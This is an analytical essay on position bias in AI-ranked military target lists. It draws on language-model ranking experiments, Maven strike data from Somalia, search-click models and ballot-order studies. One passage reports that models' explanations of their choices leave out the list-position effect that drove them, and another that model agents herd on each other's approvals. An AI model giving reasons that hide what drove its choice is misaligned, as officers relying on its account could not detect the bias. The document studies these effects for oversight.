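A priority list is meant to help the commander choose which 20 of the 50 lawful targets to strike. If the list is good, most approvals should fall near the top. On this view, approvals spread evenly from first place to last would be worrying, because they would suggest the ranking was worthless or the reviewers ignored it.

### The argument from scarce resources

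Doctrine from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defines targeting as "selecting and prioritizing targets" and matching a response to them. The commander ranks the campaign's objectives, and those rankings set the priorities among targets. The US Air Force adds that a target matters only as far as it supports something the enemy does that the commander needs to affect, not merely because it exists or even because it is a crucial part of an enemy system. Planners who forget this end up "target servicing," which means matching available weapons to available targets.

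Suppose the 50 targets have values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 50. Twenty picked at random would have a total value of 510 on average, while the top 20 have a total of 810, so a commander with a good ranking gets 59 percent more from the same weapons. Officers who have time to check only part of a list also lose least by starting with the most important targets. Some hospitals let software move urgent scans up a radiologist's worklist for the same reason.

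Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how tight these limits are in an air campaign. Planning one day of strikes takes 72 hours and routinely covers hundreds of targets, each of which needs a suitable weapon, an aircraft, a crew and often a refueling tanker. Staff have mostly built the prioritized list in spreadsheets and slides, and it locks 36 hours before the day begins. Only a few aircraft stand by for late changes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two watched Gen. Tommy Franks grow frustrated because he had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent.

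Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software could build the list faster and make late changes practical. They write that Maven has already done something similar for the Army in developing and prioritizing targets for ground fire. They don't specify whether the software computes the priority order or helps users set it.

Neither they nor the doctrine manuals cover how approvals should be distributed along the list. Their argument implies that approvals will cluster, but only if the order reflects merit.

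### How much clustering merit can justify

No software observes merit directly. It computes a score from imperfect evidence, so:

score = merit + error

Two nominations may both have a true merit of 70, yet the software scores one 74 and the other 67, perhaps because a satellite happened to pass over the first on a clear day. With another day's images, the scores could easily be reversed. If only one weapon is left, it goes to the higher-ranked nomination, which is ahead only by chance. That approval doesn't show that the list is working well.

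When merit does differ, the better nomination usually ranks higher, but how often depends on the size of the error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then for two nominations whose merit differs by d:

P(better one ranks higher) = Φ(d / (σ√2))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. With an error of 10 points, a nomination that is better by 20 points ranks higher 92 percent of the time. One that is better by 5 points ranks higher only 64 percent of the time, and if two nominations have equal merit, each ranks higher 50 percent of the time.

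The same reasoning gives a limit for a whole list. Suppose that exactly half of 100 nominations deserve approval and that merit also follows a bell curve. A perfect ranking puts all 50 deserving nominations in the top half. If ρ is the correlation between score and merit, the share of the top half that deserves approval is, on average:

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

When the error varies as much as merit does, ρ is about 0.71 and the share is 75 percent. Accurate reviewers would then approve 37 or 38 nominations in the top half and 12 or 13 in the bottom half. If the reviewers instead approved 45 and 5, the list's quality would explain only part of the difference, and the rest would have to have another cause, such as the display or a shortage of time.

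The size of the error in any army's target scores is not public, but there are reasons to think it isn't small. The U.S. Air Force calls targeting "inherently estimative" and warns that analysts often can't observe what a target does for the enemy, so they may have to speculate. Showing a confidence level doesn't solve this, because AI classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out.

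### Language models as rankers

A US defense official has described ranking targets as a possible use of language models. If a model does the ranking, the order in which it receives the candidates can add another kind of error. Accounts of Claude's role in targeting contradict each other, but Georgia Tech (2026) reports that the US military has used Claude with Maven to prioritize targets in Venezuela as well as Iran.

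Software can rank candidates by putting all their descriptions into one prompt and having a language model compare them. The candidates have no natural order, but the model receives them as a sequence. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, and they encode each word's position. Such a model therefore processes the third description without any information from the 20th, and the same candidate can score differently if its place in the prompt changes.

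Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, measured this by asking a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to rank lists of 25 films for a user. They moved a film irrelevant to the user through all 25 places in the prompt and left the other films as they were. Its average rank in the output varied by about three places. It ranked highest when it was slightly before the middle of the prompt, and lower when it was at the very start or toward the end. Its rank showed almost no change in a version of the model they built to ignore input order.

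Order had more influence when the candidates were books and clothing than when they were films. Zhang and colleagues suggest that position may matter more when the descriptions give a model less information. They haven't shown that this is the cause, but if they are right, the effect would be strongest for nominations with thin intelligence files.

Longer lists appear to worsen position bias. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 160 options, one of them correct. As the number of options grew, accuracy fell and the models' choices crowded toward the early positions. A correct answer placed later in a long list was less likely to displace a wrong answer that the model already favored. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text didn't reproduce the decline, so prompt length alone can't explain it. Splitting the options into small groups whose winners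 then competed raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points at 160 options, as did combining the model's answers over several shuffled orders.

Another remedy is to have the model score each candidate separately. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this completely removed the effect of input order, but ranking quality fell from 0.83 to 0.76 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. Separate scoring can also be biased by the order in which the possible scores are listed. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models grade texts by choosing from a shuffled list of possible scores. An unbiased model would have chosen each of the five positions 20 percent of the time. When grading news summaries, one model chose the first position 28 percent of the time and another chose the last position 31 percent of the time.

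Changing only the order of the scores changed which answer ranked first on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Some of those changes may only have broken ties, because each prompt had four competing answers and the grades were whole numbers. Xu and colleagues shuffled the grades, not the candidates, so their result is relevant to systems that grade targets one at a time. It doesn't show that appearing early in a prompt helps a target.

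Not every model has a serious position bias. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the six models that Xu and colleagues tested, chose the first and last places 20 and 21 percent of the time on the same summaries. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked 12 models to pick one of five invented hotels. They randomized each hotel's place on the list, price, guest rating and other features. Across all the models, first place had a modest effect, worth about as much as a price cut of $12 a night. One model's preference for first place was roughly ten times as strong as this overall effect. If each model counted equally, the other 11 averaged less than a fifth of the overall effect, so most were probably close to neutral, although opposite biases could have canceled out.

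Baig and colleagues also compared the models' choices with the reasons they gave, and found that list position affected the choices but the reasons did not mention it. An officer who asks a model to explain its ranking may therefore get a sensible account of the target's importance that leaves out the effect of input order.

None of these experiments used intelligence on targets, and many of the models were small or are now old. The experiments show that the problem can occur and that its size and direction depend on the model, so an army would have to test the one it uses. It could give the model the same nominations in several random orders and check how much the ranking changes.

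Rerunning the model on the same input would not reveal a bias toward certain input positions. If the software always feeds in nominations in order of arrival, or in yesterday's order of priority, the same ones benefit every time and the ranking looks stable. This bias affects the priority rank before any person sees the list, and reviewers who favor whatever is at the top would add a second bias.

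### Early Maven in Somalia

Supporters of AI-assisted targeting often say it is more accurate, which would be a reason to trust the software's choices. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and the civilian-harm monitor Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Airwars' records of US strikes in Somalia give that claim little support.

In *Maven's dawn*, published in November 2026, Shabibi used those records to compare the periods before and after December 2017, when, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven's software for detecting objects in video reached an air base in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date. The number of strikes attributed to US forces rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number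 of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so only about 19 of the additional deaths reflect more deaths per strike. Deaths per strike is closer to a measure of accuracy than the total is, and it rose by about a third, whereas a more accurate system should have lowered it.

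But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Around the same time, the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* describes how the authority to strike had already been widened in 2016, under President Obama. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths without Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

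The figures therefore can't show that Maven caused the increase. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version of the analysis that The Intercept published, concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support that conclusion.

The early software detected people and vehicles in video. The counts don't show where a target stood on any list or who approved it, so they don't test ranking. An army could detect targets badly and rank them well, or the reverse.

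### A valuable target can still be unlawful

An outdated copy is enough to leave an unlawful target at the top of a list ranked by value. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that different commands often work from separate copies of the target list. If new information moves a target to the no-strike list, staff with an old copy will still see it in its former place.

Combining value and validity in one score doesn't fix this. If the software multiplies a target's value by the probability that it is lawful, a headquarters with a value of 100 and a 60 percent chance of being lawful scores 60, while a depot with a value of 50 and a 99 percent chance scores 49.5. The headquarters ranks first despite a 40 percent chance that attacking it would be unlawful. Reviewers therefore need to decide whether a target is valid before they consider its value.

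Software can help with that separate check. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Palantir's Target Workbench has an optional AI tool that searches data for signs that a strike would endanger civilians or civilian infrastructure. Officers could therefore skip it for a target that already looks important.

Whether approvals should cluster at the top of the list also depends on whether reviewers are judging value or validity. A commander choosing 20 targets from a validated list should take most of them from the top, because the most valuable targets are ranked there. Officers who check only whether each nomination is lawful have no reason to favor the top. If 90 percent of nominations are lawful at every level of value, accurate reviewers will approve about 45 of the top 50 and 45 of the bottom 50, however well the software ranks them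 by value. If they approve 45 and 25 instead, a good ranking by value can't explain the difference, unless the most valuable targets are also the ones most likely to be lawful.

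## Position effects in search engines and recommender systems

In web search, where a click is roughly equivalent to an approval, researchers have often measured how much of a top item's advantage comes from its position.

Neither click counts nor approval counts alone can show whether position affects people's choices, because the first item may simply be better. Researchers therefore move results to new places without changing their content. The change in a result's clicks after it moves reflects position, and the clicks it keeps reflect its merit.

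### Swapping and reversing results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions. In the first round, which produced usable eye recordings from 29 students, participants looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more.

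In a second round with 22 new students, the researchers secretly rearranged the results. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked. The table counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

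| Result the judges preferred | Google's order: clicked first, second | Top two swapped: clicked first, second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19, 1 | 15, 1 |
| Second | 5, 2 | 10, 7 |
| Neither | 9, 1 | 11, 3 |

If only merit mattered, the better result would get the same share of clicks in either position. In Google's order, it got 19 of 20 clicks when it was first and 2 of 7 when it was second. The bottom row compares results that the judges rated equal, so it comes closest to the test that distinguishes the three views of target lists. Across both arrangements, the first result got 20 of the 24 clicks in that row. However, the judges' ties may hide small differences in quality, and all of these clicks came from a few students.

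The quality of the results still affected clicks. When the order of results was reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so students did look further down the list when the top results were poor. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) used the same three arrangements and reported that students strongly favored higher results even when they looked less relevant. With the worse arrangements, students examined the results more carefully but still succeeded less often. The two papers share several authors and a design, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent experiments would be.

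In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) gave 30 science undergraduates in Dublin 16 questions and a copy of Google that showed each list of results in either normal or reversed order. Google's first-ranked result got 70 percent of first clicks when it was shown at the top and 10 percent when it was shown at the bottom. The tenth-ranked result got 41 percent at the top and 2 percent at the bottom. Another 14 students, who ranked shuffled results by hand, largely agreed with Google's order, so the tenth result usually was worse. Moving it to the top therefore increased its share of first clicks about 20-fold, but that share was still 29 percentage points lower than the first-ranked result's share in the same position.

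A decade after Pan's paper, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany, and the effect looked weaker (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, 2018). Google's top result received about 80 percent of first clicks in its usual place, about 55 percent in second place and about 50 percent in tenth. The drop of 30 percentage points from first to tenth place was half the drop that Keane and colleagues had measured. Relevance influenced what students clicked more than position did, although position had more influence on where they looked.

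Many of these students were studying library and information subjects, and Schultheiß and colleagues suspect that courses on web searching made them more discerning. If so, their behavior may predict that of trained officers better than ordinary students' behavior would. The method could also have exaggerated the role of relevance, because students rated the results after finishing each task and may have given higher ratings to results they had clicked, to be consistent with their choices. Position still had a statistically significant effect on the students' clicks.

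### Looking and choosing

A result in a low place can lose clicks because people don't see it or because they see it and pass it over. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, measured both. They took pages of ten results from Microsoft's search engine, picked the best result for each task and moved it among six places. These are the percentages of their 18 participants who looked at the best result and who clicked it when they were searching for a piece of information:

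| Place of the best result | Looked at it | Clicked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 89 |
| 2 | 94 | 33 |
| 4 | 89 | 17 |
| 5 | 44 | 17 |
| 7 | 39 | 6 |
| 8 | 22 | 0 |

When the best result was in fourth place, 16 of the 18 people looked at it but only 3 clicked it. People were almost as likely to look at it there as in first place, but the share of those who clicked after looking fell from about 95 percent to 19 percent. When it was further down, most people never looked at it. If reviewers of a target queue behaved the same way, a log of which folders they opened would miss most of the bias near the top.

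The effect was smaller when people were looking for a particular website, which is easier to recognize. They clicked the right result about as often when it was second (83 percent) as when it was first (78 percent), though only 39 percent clicked it when it was fourth. Position seems to matter more when merit is hard to judge from the screen, as a target's often is.

People often looked at the best result without clicking it. Guan and Cutrell suggest that these people followed the search engine's ranking instead of their own judgment. That fits the steering view, but a "look" could be as short as a tenth of a second, too short to read much. Some people may also have clicked a higher result before they had properly considered the best one.

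Keane and colleagues lean toward satisficing, or taking the first result that seems good enough, as the explanation for why people favor the top of the list. Trust in the search engine can't be the only cause, because people in an experiment they cite still favored the top when the results appeared as plain text.

### Models of a click

Researchers use mathematical models to separate these causes. The simplest is the position-based model:

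P(click at place k) = θₖ × γ

Here θₖ is the chance that a person examines position k, and γ is the chance that they find the item relevant once they have examined it. This resembles the product of review and approval from the first section, except that position has no further effect once the person examines the item. The model also assumes that the chance of examination depends only on position, not on the other results.

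Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the order of results on a major search engine and compared several explanations for how the clicks changed. Simple position models fit poorly. The best explanation for the places near the top was a cascade, in which people read downward and leave as soon as they see something worthwhile:

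P(click at place k) = (1 − γ₁) × … × (1 − γₖ₋₁) × γₖ

Suppose every item has a relevance of 0.4. Then the chances of a click at the first three places are:

First: 0.40

Second: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Third: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144

The third item gets about a third as many clicks as the first, although they are equally relevant. A position-based model with examination chances of 1, 0.6 and 0.36 predicts the same click rates, so clicks on this page can't distinguish the two models. Their predictions differ if the first item's relevance rises to 0.9. The cascade model then predicts that the second item's chance of being clicked will fall to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, because most people will already have left, while the position-based model still predicts 0.24.

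The Dublin experiment allows a rough check of the position-based and cascade models. When each was placed at the top, Google's best result got 1.7 times as many first clicks as its tenth result (70 against 41 percent). When each was at the bottom, the ratio was about 5 (10 against 2 percent). The position-based model predicts the same ratio in both positions. If 0.70 and 0.41 are the two results' relevances, the cascade model predicts a ratio of 3.4 at the bottom, because a good result at the top stops more people from reaching the bottom. This is closer to the observed ratio but still too low.

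The cascade model makes sense when people need only one result. A reviewer who must rule on every nomination has no reason to stop after the first good one, so the model fits an officer picking a target from a list better than it fits item-by-item approval.

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, dropped the assumption that people click only relevant items. In their trust-bias model, a person who has examined an item may still misjudge it, and the chance of this depends on its place:

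P(click at place k) = θₖ × [ε⁺ₖ × γ + ε⁻ₖ × (1 − γ)]

The new terms are the chance of clicking an examined item if it is relevant (ε⁺) and if it isn't (ε⁻). As an invented example, suppose that people examine two items, one at the top and one lower down, each with a 0.4 chance of being relevant. They click every relevant item in either place, but they also click 30 percent of irrelevant items at the top and 5 percent lower down. The top item's chance of a click is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the lower item's is 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.43. This model comes closest to what the steering view predicts for target lists, where ε⁻ would be the chance that a reviewer approves a nomination that doesn't deserve it.

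In *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), Ma models a person who knows that the order is informative but imperfect and who spends a little time inspecting each item. This person rationally concentrates on the top of the list. They may stop after one item because it is excellent, because it is so poor that the rest of the page seems not worth reading, or because they had already decided to stop there. They are more likely to continue after a mediocre first item. If a log records only how far someone read, researchers can't tell from it whether the person was satisfied or gave up.

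Ma's model assumes that the searcher is the one harmed by a bad choice. In targeting, a wrongful approval mostly harms other people, so an amount of checking that suits a busy reviewer may be far too little.

### Correcting a click log

If researchers know how often people examine each place, they can correct for items that people missed. Suppose a result in third place gets 60 clicks in 1,000 showings, a click rate of 6 percent, but people examine that place only 30 percent of the time. Dividing gives:

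0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20

The result therefore appealed to 20 percent of the people who looked at it. This calculation is called inverse-propensity correction, where an item's propensity is its chance of being examined. If everyone examined the result in first place, it would need 200 clicks to match that rate.

The same correction works for one of the invented queues in the first section but not for another. In the capacity case, reviewers saw all of the top half and approved 40 nominations, but saw only a fifth of the bottom half and approved 8. The correction gives 40 / 1 = 40 and 8 / 0.2 = 40, the true number of deserving nominations in each half. In the display case, reviewers saw everything, so the correction divides both counts by 1 and leaves them unchanged. An analyst who relied on it would conclude that a worthless ranking was good.

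Even in the successful case, the correction assumes that the nominations reviewed from the bottom half are typical of it. If reviewers worked straight down the list, they reviewed only ranks 51 to 60 of that half, and those ten were typical in the example only because the ranking was unrelated to merit. No calculation can recover the merit of a nomination that had no chance of being opened.

To correct for trust bias as well, analysts have to subtract the mistaken clicks before they divide. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) sets out this kind of correction. In the queue with the biased display, reviewers approved all 24 deserving nominations in the top half and 16 of the 26 others, so ε⁺ was 1 and ε⁻ was about 0.62. They approved 80 percent of the top half overall, and the correction gives:

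(0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.48

That is 24 of the 50, the right answer. But an analyst who guessed that ε⁻ was 0.5 would get 0.60, or 30 nominations. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that inaccurate estimates of the bias leave the corrected figures biased too. For a target list, estimating ε⁻ would mean finding out which approved nominations were wrong, which armies often struggle to do.

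### Estimating the bias in live systems

The chance that people examine an item is hard to estimate from ordinary click logs. If an item gets clicks 20 percent of the time, people may examine it half the time and like it in 40 percent of those cases, or examine it a quarter of the time and like it in 80 percent of those cases. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) point out that many such combinations can fit the same clicks equally well, yet standard methods give a single estimate without showing how uncertain it is. Their model gives a range of plausible values for each factor, though they caution that these ranges only approximate the real uncertainty.

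To estimate position bias, the same or similar items have to appear in different positions. More clicks don't necessarily help if each item always appears in the same place. The cleanest way to vary positions is to shuffle the list, which *Ranking metrics on non-shuffled traffic* (2019) describes as the gold standard but often impossible or too expensive. Companies lose money when they show customers a bad order, so they often shuffle results for only a small percentage of users, according to Wang, Golbandi and colleagues in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*. Changing the ranking software can also help, because it moves some items without deliberate shuffling.

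A small amount of shuffled data can help correct the rest. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), managers rated answers that language models had given to workplace tasks. Some managers saw the answers in random order and others saw them in a fixed order. The researchers estimated how ratings varied with position, adjusted the fixed-order ratings, and recounted how many reached 7, the threshold for success. An upward adjustment of 0.3 points would turn a 6.8 into a success, so a small position effect can change a yes-or-no result. Rating answers one by one resembles approving nominations more than clicking a search result does.

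Other recent work tries to avoid shuffling. The method in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) first predicts where the ranking software will place each item, then uses the difference between the predicted and actual places to correct for position. It generally beat methods based on inverse propensity and worked about equally well with good and bad rankers. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for combining every kind of user bias into one number, which makes it difficult to correct for position and trust together.

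Results from real logs are mixed. Ma cites earlier research on the Chinese search engine Baidu in which standard propensity corrections didn't consistently bring rankings closer to experts' judgments. Ma's own method, which learns from how far people read, matched the experts' judgments more closely than comparable methods trained on clicks. Without expert judgments like Baidu's to check the correction against, a corrected approval log could look more reliable than it is.

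### Recommendations in random order

Recommender systems allow larger experiments than the eye-tracking studies, with people who don't know they are taking part. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) analyzed about 10 million recommendations of research articles, shown in lists of six to users of Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a reference manager. The system shuffled about half the lists. Without position bias, every position in the shuffled lists should have had about the same click rate.

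On Sowiport, the top position had a click rate of 0.189 percent, 53 percent higher than the expected 0.123 percent. On JabRef, it was 87 percent higher than expected. Click rates fell from one position to the next about as steeply in the shuffled lists as in the ranked ones. Position alone could therefore produce nearly all of the decline in the ranked lists, which an analyst without the shuffled lists might have mistaken for evidence of a good ranking.

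Users could still recognize quality. The article that the system considered most relevant got about 29 percent more clicks than the average for its position. On Sowiport, articles picked at random from the whole library had a click rate of 0.012 percent, about a tenth of the rate for the system's recommendations. Position therefore mattered more than the differences among six reasonable suggestions but much less than the difference between a reasonable suggestion and an irrelevant one. If target reviewers behave similarly, they would reject an obviously bad nomination anywhere on the list, and position would mostly affect the close cases.

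Not every experiment with recommendations has found the effect. Collins and colleagues describe one small study in which position had no effect on clicks, and another in which it mattered less than how desirable the item was when the researchers encouraged people to examine the list closely. The second result gives some support to the individual-review view, since armies also tell their reviewers to look closely. But clicking on or skipping an article has little consequence, so neither the large effect nor the small ones transfer directly to decisions about strikes.

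### People and language models

Position bias appears to be stronger in people than in many language models. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents each pick four songs to assess from a list of 48 unfamiliar titles. In one condition, each agent saw the titles in a random order, with no information about the songs' popularity. With 1,440 agents for each of 13 models, most models picked about equally from all 48 positions. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred earlier ones.

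The human figures came from Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. People who saw the songs in a randomly ordered column favored the early ones much more than most of the models did. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that this is because people lack the mental capacity to consider all 48 songs, whereas a model processes the whole list.

The comparison is imperfect because the people listened to music and chose how many songs to try, while the models read titles and lyrics and had to pick exactly four. Low position bias in picking songs also doesn't guarantee low bias in ranking, as the earlier experiments with films and long lists of options showed. Still, the result is a reason to test the reviewers of a target list for position bias, as well as the software.

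### Feedback loops

Position bias does more damage when software learns from the choices it has influenced. Suppose a system ranks two items by their past clicks. People examine the first place every time and the second place 60 percent of the time. The first item has a relevance of 0.4 and the second a relevance of 0.5. After 1,000 visitors, their expected clicks are:

First: 1,000 × 1 × 0.4 = 400

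Second: 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300

The worse item stays on top, and its lead grows with every visitor. To overtake it, the second item would need a relevance above 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Keane and colleagues warned in 2008 that search engines could overpromote a page in this way once it had gained some early popularity.

The Music Lab experiments show how such a loop can begin among real people. In some versions, participants could see how many times others had downloaded each song. Hashemi and colleagues reanalyzed the data to see whether a song's later popularity was better predicted by its popularity among the first 30 participants or by its appeal to people who saw no download counts. Appeal was the better predictor when the songs and their counts appeared in a randomly arranged grid, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.32 for early popularity. When the songs were listed in a single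 column ordered by downloads, early popularity was the better predictor, at 0.72 against 0.56. The layout changed along with the order, so order may not explain the whole difference.

People partly corrected the errors over time. In 15 of the 16 groups that saw download counts, popularity matched the songs' appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The language models corrected errors much less reliably, although most had shown little position bias. They were responding to the popularity counts themselves, so a group of models reviewing targets could still follow one another's approvals even if list order affected none of them.

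Testing a new ranking against the old one may not break the feedback loop. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe this problem at the gaming company Roblox. During a test, a new recommender usually gets a small share of users and relies on data shaped by the old system. The results therefore often favor the old system, and a company may reject a replacement that would have done better if all users had received it.

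A better ranking can make it harder to collect evidence about lower-ranked items. In Ma's model, people have more reason to trust the top of a more accurate list and are more likely to find something good there, so they stop sooner. The log then contains fewer observations of lower items, including any that the software ranked too low. Targeting software that learned from approvals could have the same problem. Officers might approve the top nominations for good reasons, but the software would learn almost nothing about the ones they never reached.

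## Ballots with randomly ordered names

In some elections, the law requires officials to draw the order of names on the ballot by lot. Candidates at the top are then on average no better and no better known than the rest, so across many contests, any extra votes for the first-listed candidates come from their position. Researchers who study search engines have to disturb a ranking that mostly reflects merit to isolate the same effect.

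### California's alphabet lottery

Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court struck down both that practice and alphabetical order, relying partly on a study that attributed at least five percentage points of the vote to being listed first. The legislature replaced them with a lottery. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) describes how officials put each letter of the alphabet in a capsule, shake the capsules and draw them one at a time. The order drawn becomes the alphabet for every letter of a surname, so Campbell comes before Carlson only if M was drawn before R. The drawing takes place after candidates have entered, so no one can choose a race for its ballot order.

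In statewide races, California uses the randomly drawn order of names only in the first of its 80 assembly districts. In each district after that, the name at the top moves to the bottom and the others move up. Researchers can then compare a candidate's vote share in districts where the candidate was listed first with the same candidate's share elsewhere.

Because there is only one drawing per election, the results of a single race can still be misleading. An earlier study found that George W. Bush did more than nine points better in California in 2000 where he was first on the ballot than where he was last. With seven candidates, Bush was first in only 11 or 12 districts. Ho and Imai found that the share of registered Republicans varied with his ballot position in almost the same way, although ballot order can't have affected who registered before the election. Bush happened to be listed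 first in districts that were more Republican. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other places, his advantage fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

To average out such accidents, they combined the results for 473 candidates in 80 statewide races from 1978 to 2002. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from being listed first instead of anywhere else.

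| Candidates | General election | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In a general election, the party label gives voters a reason to choose a Democrat or a Republican wherever the name appears on the ballot. In a primary, all the candidates share the same label, so it can't help voters choose among them. Being listed first in a primary added about two percentage points to the vote share of candidates in both major parties. In seven of 59 primary races, the runner-up's gain from being listed first could have exceeded the winner's margin.

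The near-zero figures for the major parties in general elections have a margin of error of about one point, so they rule out an effect close to Bush's nine points but not a small one. The minor parties' gains in these elections also look small, but some minor-party candidates had so few votes that being listed first may have doubled their share.

### From presidents to school boards

Ohio rotates names from precinct to precinct, so each candidate's turns at the top are spread over many more places than in California, which rotates them by district. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, Miller and Krosnick (1998) analyzed 118 races in Ohio's three largest counties in 1992. Name order had a statistically significant effect in 57 of them, nearly always favoring the candidate listed first. In two-candidate races with a significant advantage for first place, candidates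 did 2.7 points better on average when listed first than when listed second. That average overstates the typical effect, because small effects are less likely to reach significance. Among the races without a significant effect, those that leaned toward first place did so by an average of 1.1 points.

Miller and Krosnick found stronger effects in races with no party labels, little publicity or no incumbent. In each of the three counties, presidential candidates Bill Clinton and George H. W. Bush gained less than half a point from being listed first instead of last. Candidates for the board of education in Franklin County, which includes Columbus, gained between 2.7 and 5.1 points. But John Glenn, who was famous as a former astronaut and sitting senator, still gained 2.3 points there.

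Miller and Krosnick concluded that effects of this size had probably done little harm to American democracy. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, thought this too optimistic, because the Ohio study had looked only at general elections. They analyzed 79 contests in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, in which the order of names rotated across 5,616 precincts with about 80 voters each. In 71 of the contests, candidates did better when listed first than in any other position. In the four statewide contests, the first position got 1.6 to 2.3 points more than an equal share of the vote. In the local contests, the median advantage was 3.6 points, although many were too small to give precise estimates.

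In seven contests, the advantage of being listed first was larger than the winner's margin. One was a US House primary that Anthony Weiner won by fewer than 500 votes out of 45,113. He beat Melinda Katz by 3,729 votes to 3,110 on ballots that listed him first, but she beat him by 3,575 to 3,282 on ballots that listed her first. If every ballot had listed Katz first, she would probably have gone to Congress instead.

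Koppell and Steen's research began as evidence for a lawsuit against New York State's ballot lottery. The plaintiff, G. Oliver Koppell, was the father of one of them and the father-in-law of the other, and had lost one of the statewide contests they studied. But they used official election returns, and their statewide estimates are close to Ho and Imai's for California primaries.

### Who wins local office

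California also uses the alphabet lottery for city council and school board elections, but doesn't rotate the names, so the same candidate is listed first on every ballot in a race. Researchers therefore can't compare how one candidate does in different positions, but they can check whether candidates listed first win more often than chance predicts.

Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, counted the winners from each ballot position in 7,846 contests between 1995 and 2008. In 523 of these, for example, five candidates competed for two seats. If order had no effect, each position would have produced about 209 winners. The actual numbers, from first position to fifth, were 247, 213, 200, 174 and 212.

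Across all the contests, candidates in first place won 55.1 percent of the time, when chance predicted 50.3 percent. Meredith and Salant express the difference as a share of the contests that these candidates would otherwise have lost:

(55.1 − 50.3) / (100 − 50.3) ≈ 0.10

Being listed first therefore turns about one in ten losses into a win, which changes the result of about one in 20 elections overall.

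Only candidates listed first benefited. Those listed second won slightly less often than chance predicted, and those in the middle of the list did worst. Clicks on search results usually decline more gradually from the top. Candidates who had won when listed first were also more likely to lose the next election, which suggests that ballot order had helped elect some weaker candidates.

Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, extended the same archive to 29,076 local elections between 1995 and 2021. Because the two datasets overlap, the agreement between the studies is not independent confirmation. Being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points to the chance of winning. The effect was largest for obscure offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and was not statistically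 significant for mayors.

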